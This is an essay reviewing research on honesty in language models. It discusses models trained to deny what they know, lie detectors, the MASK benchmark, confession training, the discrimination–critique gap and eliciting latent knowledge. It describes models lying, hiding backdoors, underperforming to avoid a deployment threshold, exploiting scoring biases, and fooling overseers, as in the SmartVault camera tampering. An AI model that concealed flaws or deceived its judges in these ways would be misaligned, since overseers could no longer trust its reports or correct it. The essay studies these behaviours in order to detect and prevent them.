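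Some of these models may not believe what they deny. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that a model might have learned to give its denial automatically, without holding any belief that contradicts it. They tested the gender models on new tasks and found that the version trained to treat users as female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning. When asked to translate a user's sentence into French, one of these models reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine form "allée". When the user asked whether it knew her gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and then denied it. On new tasks where gender was relevant, the gender models built on the newer of two base models used the intended gender 78% of the time, which is better evidence of a stable belief.

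Lie detectors did badly on the models trained to lie. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the original models when a prompt told them to lie. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.) A judge that read the written reasoning got 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

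Cooney and colleagues also describe a circularity in this whole line of research. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Test cases can therefore include only lies that some method can detect. They would exclude any flaw that a model omits without being trained to and that no method reveals.

### Getting a silent model to review itself

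The closest parallel to a missing critique comes from a model that Anthropic's researchers designed for another auditing game. It had learned to exploit invented biases in how its answers were scored, such as a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries in parentheses, and never to admit doing so. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, added extra weights to a public copy of the model and trained them to review its answers honestly. They switched these weights on only after the model had answered.

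| Reviewer | Answers exploiting a bias flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| The ordinary model it was based on | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The examples used to train the extra weights contained none of the invented biases. One version did equally well overall even though its training left out every topic related to exploiting scores. This is expected if training brings out knowledge the model already had. The exact bias also sometimes appeared in the reviews, and an outsider couldn't have known about it.

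The comparison with the ordinary model is less clear because that model wasn't trained in honest reviewing, so some of the difference may come from that training rather than from knowledge of the biases. The percentages also measure verdicts, so they don't show how often the written reviews gave the right explanation.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors. This training transferred to hidden objectives, which the models became more likely to admit even when a prompt pressured them not to. A similar transfer in a critic would make its earlier silence look more like a habit than an inability.

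### Lying, misleading, withholding and candour

Suppose a model reviews a program and knows that its login code has a security hole. There are several things it could write without disclosing the hole:

- "I found no security problems" is a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. Cooney and colleagues use a broader definition that doesn't require an intent to deceive.
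- "The program checks its input carefully" could be true but misleading, if the model writes it to suggest that the program is safe. To mislead is to lead someone toward a false belief, with or without a false statement.
- A review that discusses only the variable names withholds the hole, because the model knows about it and could have mentioned it. It may also mislead, since a person who asked for the most serious flaw would conclude that the model had found nothing worse.

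Candour means telling people what they would want to know, even if they haven't asked exactly the right question. A candid reviewer would report the security hole, and would also say if it suspected a problem elsewhere that it couldn't identify.

On a narrow view, honesty requires only that a model not assert what it believes to be false. This is easier to test than a standard that also covers omissions. Researchers can compare a statement with a belief, but every critique leaves something out, and it is hard to decide which omissions matter. The narrow view also allows a reviewer to withhold information for a good reason, such as protecting someone's privacy, without being dishonest.

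On a broader view of honesty, an assistant asked to find flaws should report every flaw it knows of. The person asked because they can't find the flaws alone, and they will treat a short list as a sign that the work is sound. If a code reviewer mentions the variable names but leaves out a security hole it knows about, it defeats the purpose of the review, even if every sentence it writes is true.

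Taken literally, the duty to report everything is too demanding. A model may have dozens of minor objections, and a long list would bury the important one. It's more reasonable to require the most serious flaws it knows of, along with any serious suspicion that it can't explain. How this applies depends on the reason for the silence:

A model may be unable to put a flaw it detects into words. It has no obligation to give a description it can't produce, so leaving the description out isn't dishonest on either view. But it may still be able to report that something is wrong. If it detects a flaw and writes "this proof is correct", it is asserting something that conflicts with its own verdict.

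A model may suspect that an answer is flawed because of many weak cues. To be candid, it has to report the suspicion, even if it can't give one decisive reason. If the prompt demands a reason, though, the model may invent one. OpenAI's instructions in 2022 made this problem worse by discouraging vague remarks. The invented reason is false, but it is a lie only if the model believes it is false, and the model may have no belief about it.

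A model may leave out a flaw because it is imitating what a typical labeler would write. It isn't asserting a falsehood, and it has no aim that the omission serves, so it is honest in the narrow sense of not lying or trying to deceive. It falls short of a broader standard of honesty that includes telling people what they need to know, because it could have mentioned the flaw. "Uncandid" seems a better description than "deceptive", and the developers who chose the training examples are responsible for much of the failure.

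**Rewards for pleasing critiques.** If the model tells a user that an essay is excellent after privately judging it poor, it is dishonest on both views. If it names two small flaws but omits the one that would upset the user, it is dishonest only on the broader view. It is hard to say whether the model intends to mislead. Training made it more likely to leave people with a false impression, even if nobody trained it to deceive.

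**Concealment** is dishonest on the broader view, and it is the case that matters most for safety. On the narrow view, a model that hides a backdoor by saying nothing about it is still honest. A defender of the narrow view can consistently reply that silence may be dangerous without being dishonest, and that developers should test for both. But then evidence that a model is honest in the narrow sense can't reassure anyone who relies on its critiques.

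### What MASK measures

Ren and colleagues designed MASK to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that believes the US poverty rate in 2020 was 9%, when it was really 11.4%, is inaccurate but honest if it says 9%. If it believes the correct figure and says 4%, its belief is accurate but it is lying. Many tests that companies had described as measuring honesty would have rewarded the model only for knowing the right figure.

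The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each with a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of scenario:

- lying about well-known facts
- lying about facts supplied in the prompt
- standing by an earlier falsehood
- inventing statistics
- continuing a draft that contains falsehoods
- producing disinformation on request

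To find out what the model believes, the researchers generally ask it about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check whether the belief is consistent. Another model extracts the claims from all the replies, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. A reply doesn't count as a lie if the model avoids the question or has no consistent belief.

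In early 2025, ten leading models lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. None was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Companies have since replaced these models.

The automatic scoring had some errors. It agreed with the researchers' hand labels for 150 examples 86.4% of the time. The researchers also removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier replies. Its answers agreed with the benchmark 83.6% of the time. So in many cases, changing the prompt was enough to get the truth from a model that had just said something else.

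Some of the lies would not deceive the user. If a user asks for a false press release, the model's statements could mislead the public, but the user knows they are false. It is still useful to know that a model will write such a release, but this is different from a reviewer hiding a flaw from the person who asked for the review.

Researchers could adapt the method to critiques by asking the model for a verdict under neutral conditions and then having it review the same work for someone who wants approval. If the model consistently called a report flawed in the neutral condition but told an anxious author that the report had no flaws, that would count as a lie.

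If a model's critique mentioned a misplaced comma but not a false conclusion, MASK wouldn't count this as a lie, because Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded lies of omission. Their honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model that avoided every question would get a perfect score. MASK therefore doesn't measure most of what makes up a discrimination–critique gap.

### Training models to confess

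In December 2025, OpenAI described a method for getting models to report their own shortcomings. After the model answers, it is prompted in a separate message to write a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate model rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test can keep its reward for the test and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

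In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it said that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words and that it had failed to follow the instruction.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. If this is a share of all responses, as the wording suggests, the share of violations the model didn't confess to must be higher. For instance, if it had broken instructions in 20% of its responses, it would not have confessed to 22% of the violations.

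According to OpenAI, nearly all of these failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. If that is right, the model had no knowledge to withhold in those cases. But we would need independent evidence of what the model knew to be sure, as we would with missing critiques.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model more likely to admit it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure, when it had behaved badly, but changed its confessions little when it had behaved well. The improvement therefore can't come just from a tendency to confess to everything.

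Results seemed to get worse on one test, which was about deliberate underperformance. The prompt said that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit, which was the most important thing for anyone overseeing it to know.

### When honesty pays

Barak and colleagues explain why confession training might work even with an imperfect judge. Let v be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession, and f the probability that it accepts a false denial. The model earns more by being honest when

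v > f.

A false denial might fool the judge half the time. But a model that cheated can show how, and the judge only has to check that one claim, so v can easily be higher than 50%.

An experiment supports this. In the word-counting task, a model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answering model learned to fool the judge with false labels, but its confessions became more accurate until it admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

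The argument is less convincing for omissions. A model can confess to something minor and leave out a subtle flaw that the judge is unlikely to find. Suppose the judge notices the omission 2% of the time, but misunderstands and rejects an honest explanation of the flaw 10% of the time. If the rewards are otherwise equal, leaving the flaw out succeeds 98% of the time and reporting it succeeds 90%, so training would favor silence. A higher reward for reporting serious flaws could reverse this if the judge understands the reports often enough.

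The method could still help critics. A critic's report could include a section for uncertainties, where the critic could mention a suspicion based on many weak cues without inventing a specific flaw. Rewarding honesty separately would also reduce the incentive to please users. But Barak and colleagues warn that models may answer honestly only the questions that people think to ask. They also leave open whether a model reports more accurately on its own work than on another model's, which is one of the comparisons needed to distinguish the reasons for silence.

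### Using a gap to judge honesty

Leike told Filan that an assistant with a large gap may not be trying very hard. That could be true of a model that imitates careless critics, aims to please or conceals flaws, but not of one that has no words for what it detects. The gap is the same size in all four cases if the same number of flaws goes unnamed.

The gap also doesn't show what the model led anyone to believe, which depends on how much of its output they see. If the model writes "Yes, there is a flaw" followed by a poor explanation, a user who sees both knows that something may be wrong. Only a user who sees the explanation alone is likely to get a false impression, even though the model produced the same text in both cases.

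A large gap is therefore weak evidence of concealment, because it is also common in models that conceal nothing. Suppose researchers think that there is a 2% chance that a model is concealing flaws. They expect a large gap from 90% of models that conceal flaws and from 60% of models that don't. After finding a large gap, they should raise their estimate only slightly:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.60) = 0.03.

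The gap is more useful for choosing what to test next. The researchers can take the answers whose flaws the model detected but didn't name, and tell the model that a rival system wrote them. Suppose they expect 70% of concealing models to name the flaws in this test, but only 5% of other models. If the model names them, the researchers' estimate of the probability that it is a concealing model rises from 3% to about 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the change in the model's behavior can be much more informative than the gap itself. The researchers would still have to rule out that the model had kept quiet only to be polite, because it believed the work was its user's.

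## Eliciting latent knowledge and the meaning of a closed gap

Comparing verdicts with critiques can reveal unexpressed knowledge only if the discriminator detects the flaw. If the discriminator misses it, the gap is zero and researchers have no reason to look further. The model might still know about the flaw, because training may have taught it to report something other than what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem before OpenAI measured the gap.

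### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it, so an AI system does. For each plan the system considers, a model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. People judge the forecast video, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

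A video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. People watching the video can't tell which happened, but the predictor has to account for the fake or the tampering to forecast what the camera will show. In that sense it has latent knowledge of what happened to the diamond. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that made them all show a safe diamond.

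The proposed solution is to ask the model. Developers add a part called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will answer just as truthfully when people can't follow what is happening. This training could produce either of two reporters:

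- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. It says what the model knows.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and says that.

If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

Training may not distinguish a truthful reporter from a human simulator. In simple situations people get the answer right, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. When people mislabel examples, the human simulator scores higher. If 20 of 1,000 training labels are wrong, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000, while a perfectly truthful reporter matches 980.

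Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating the predictor's knowledge is the most natural way to answer, and they don't claim that training usually produces a human simulator. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe a coherent scenario, however unlikely, in which it fails.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system reads weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same reports and can check an answer about the temperature. But nobody measured the sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether the sun was shining. An honest system would report its best guess about the sunshine, but another system might give whatever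 answer the evaluation would count as correct.

One proof shows that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. This doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that use information beyond behavior, such as a model's hidden states.

### What a gap can reveal about a critic

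A critic that reviews a program is in much the same position as the reporter. The reviewer sees the code directly, not through a camera, but people can have all the information and still miss what it means. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its laser distance readings to its operator, but only the drone can work out the shapes of nearby objects from them.

If training rewards critiques that people approve of, the critic may learn to describe what a reviewer would believe about the program. A discriminator trained on true labels could reveal this. Suppose researchers plant a backdoor in each of 100 programs, and the reviewers whose approval trains the critic would recognize only 40 of the backdoors. A discriminator trained on the researchers' labels flags 90 of the programs and rarely flags a sound one, while the critic describes only the 40 backdoors that reviewers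 would recognize. The gap of 50 percentage points is a sign that the critic reports only what reviewers can understand.

For most difficult work, nobody has true labels. Saunders and colleagues suggest instead having more knowledgeable people provide the discriminator's labels and less knowledgeable people evaluate the answers with the critic's help. For example, security specialists could label the programs, and ordinary programmers could use the critiques. The gap would then measure how much of what specialists can recognize fails to reach the programmers, but it wouldn't capture anything that the specialists also miss.

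### How a gap can close while knowledge stays hidden

The gap can disappear if the discriminator and the critic learn from the same fallible people:

1. The model's hidden states represent a backdoor in a program.
2. Reviewers miss the backdoor and label the program as sound.
3. Training rewards the discriminator for agreeing with them, so it learns to give such programs a low score.
4. The critic learns from critiques that reviewers write or approve. None of these mention backdoors of this kind, so the critic learns to leave them out.
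5. Researchers test both on new programs, using labels from the same reviewers. Both agree with the reviewers, and the gap is zero.

In the invented example, the discriminator and the critic would now both report the 40 backdoors that reviewers recognize. If the earlier discriminator drew on knowledge the model already had, the model still represents at least 50 others. Only a test with true labels would show that both had missed 60 backdoors, and even that test wouldn't show whether the model knew about them.

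This argument requires mistakes that a model can learn to predict, unlike random slips by tired reviewers. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the errors in their own summarization labels may have been mainly slips of this kind. They thought it would be more interesting to study tasks that mislead people systematically.

A gap of any size is therefore compatible with hidden knowledge or with none:

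| | The model knows of flaws that its critiques omit | The model has no such knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | A discriminator trained on true labels flags a backdoor, but a critic trained on reviewers' approval doesn't mention it. | A discriminator recognizes a careless labeler's writing style, and the model has found no flaw that it could describe. |
| No gap | Reviewers never notice a type of backdoor, and both the discriminator and the critic learn to treat the code as sound. | A model detects every wrong digit in a set of additions and names each one. |

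Complete ignorance also belongs in the bottom right cell, so Leike's argument that a small gap is reassuring applies only to a model like the one that names every wrong digit.

To tell the cases apart, researchers who find a gap have to check whether the discriminator's verdicts depend on the flaw itself. If they find no gap, they have to ask whether the discriminator could have learned about flaws that its labelers would miss.

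### Labels from planted flaws

In the 2023 interview, Filan described the problem as a process that could settle into either of two states. In one, a person working with a good critic can train a better critic, then work with that one to train a better one still. In the other, the first critic might write "pseudo-critiques" that only sound right to people. It would help people get better at finding things that sound wrong, and they would train the next discriminator to detect what seems like a problem to them.

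Leike wanted to measure how often this happens in practice. One test would be to train a model to deceive its overseers and see whether they catch it, or how much effort it takes to get the model past them. Filan mentioned another kind of experiment, in which people who know little law work with an AI system on legal questions and lawyers check the results. Leike had doubts about this because experts also make mistakes. OpenAI had also asked people who couldn't program to look for problems in code with an assistant's help, but they didn't know what to ask it.

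Leike preferred to have AI systems plant the flaws and explain them. Suppose a model changes a calendar program so that it treats 2100 as a leap year. A reviewer could read the code several times without noticing. With the model's explanation, the reviewer can enter 29 February 2100 and see the program accept a date that doesn't exist. The label "flawed" is then correct, even though the reviewer would have missed the flaw on their own.

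Filan hoped that such labels might be trustworthy. An AI system might be able to convince people that bad work is good, but perhaps it can convince them that something is bad only when it really is. Leike maintained that people could become very confident in the labels without the flaws becoming any easier to find.

His reply does deal with the simplest human simulator. Christiano and colleagues had already considered a similar strategy, in which a trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer gets this example wrong, so training discourages copying.

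However, another bad reporter gets these examples right. It works out everything a person could conclude using human concepts, as if a very patient observer had checked all hundred weaknesses, and it can match every label the operator gives. If the AI system later tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that no person understands, this reporter will answer that nothing is wrong.

The same could happen with planted flaws. Every label depends on a reason that a person has accepted, so a discriminator may learn to detect only the flaws that people would accept once explained. A critic with similar training would describe the same flaws, so there would be no gap, but neither model would report a flaw that people couldn't understand.

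Leike's method therefore covers flaws that people overlook but can recognize when someone points them out. These probably include most bugs in ordinary software and most errors in mathematical proofs, so the method is a large improvement over labels from unaided reviewers. It still depends on which flaws the planting model inserts and can explain. People also have to test the explanations, because a model could make a harmless edit and give a convincing but false explanation of why it is a flaw.

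How much the remaining flaws matter depends on how much a model knows that people couldn't understand even with help. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to teach people the missing concepts, but they worry that producing an explanation people understand may take far more computation than training a network to predict something. In their example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does could take much more computation to train than a more powerful version of AlphaFold, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

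### A security hole that nobody knows about

The argument for a closed gap assumes that reviewers approve only critiques of flaws they would have noticed anyway. The undiscovered security hole that Saunders and colleagues describe is a counterexample. The discriminator learns from labels that mark the code as safe, but a critic rewarded for complaints that people can confirm may still describe the hole.

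In that case the critic does better than the discriminator, so the gap is negative. Researchers who treated the discriminator's score as the limit of the model's knowledge would underestimate that knowledge. The critic's advantage might not last, because once programmers know about the hole they can correct the labels and retrain the discriminator.

The critic would also have to propose the right complaint at least once before the reward could reinforce it, and a critic that only imitates people probably never would.

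Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a model may detect some security holes that it can't explain to people. They write that correct labels would be better than critiques in those cases, but that people might not be able to supply them. They cite the 2021 report on this point and warn that the gap could stay large despite much effort to close it.

A model may be able to report a flaw that it can't describe. If it truthfully answers "no" when asked whether the diamond will still be in the SmartVault, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how it would fool the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge in this sense requires a truthful verdict but not a critique, so a model could answer every such question honestly and still have a large discrimination–critique gap. But people can't check a bare "no", so they have to trust that training produced a direct translator, which is what they were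 unsure about to begin with.

### Training beyond what evaluators can check

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that feedback will be imperfect and tell the model about the flaws in it. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback the model will receive. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. The researchers hope the model has learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator and can extend this to the better one.

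In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on political texts written from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, then asked it for answers that an unbiased evaluator would want. Another model rated 64.8% of the answers even-handed when the training prompts had named the right perspective, 49.8% when they had named none, and 49.4% when the names were shuffled. But the original model, which had not been trained on the biased texts, scored 82.0%. The method prevented some of the damage from biased training, but the result doesn't show that it brought out anything the model had not already expressed.

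The other experiment was about agreeing with users who are wrong. A user answered a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether the answer was correct. If it was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for accepting it, where s measured how easily the evaluator fell for agreement. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and averaged 1, so a model without information about s earned as much, on average, by accepting wrong answers as by correcting them. A model given an accurate description of the evaluator could learn to correct the user whenever s was below 1. In the test, the model was given a description of an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement.

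| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Accurate descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

A false positive here means telling a user that a wrong answer is correct. The results for accurate descriptions varied widely around their average because three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

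The improvement also doesn't show that a model will report what evaluators can't check. The reward always depended on the true sum, and correcting the user earned more reward for half the range of s used in training. The model therefore had to extend honest behavior to a stricter evaluator, which is easier than learning honesty from feedback that never rewarded it.

Harris and colleagues acknowledge that developers may describe their evaluators inaccurately and that a model may disregard the description of an evaluator that doesn't exist. There is another difficulty in the SmartVault example. Even if the prompt describes an evaluator who always knows where the diamond is, a human simulator could answer with what people would expect that evaluator to say.

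*Unsupervised elicitation* avoids evaluators altogether. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. It worked better than training on human labels for judging which replies are helpful and harmless.

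The method uses no human labels, so it can't copy mistakes from them. But as with unsupervised probes, its labels can be consistent without being true, for example if they record what most people believe.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods of this kind find truth when another feature is more prominent. The methods included probes for truth and a way of generating labels that takes less compute than the 2025 method and that earlier work had found about as accurate. In one test, models had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from a pair, while the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Performance fell when such irrelevant features were prominent. In another test, the prompt asked whether public statements were factually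 correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning.

They also tested training sets in which 99% or all of the examples were safe, since a reviewer looking for malicious code would mostly see harmless programs. Another test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, and a good method should report low confidence on the value judgements. No method did reliably well on any of these tests. One method was to train on easy questions in the hope of getting truthful answers to hard ones, as Christiano and colleagues first proposed for the SmartVault's reporter. Combining this with unsupervised methods helped only some of the time.
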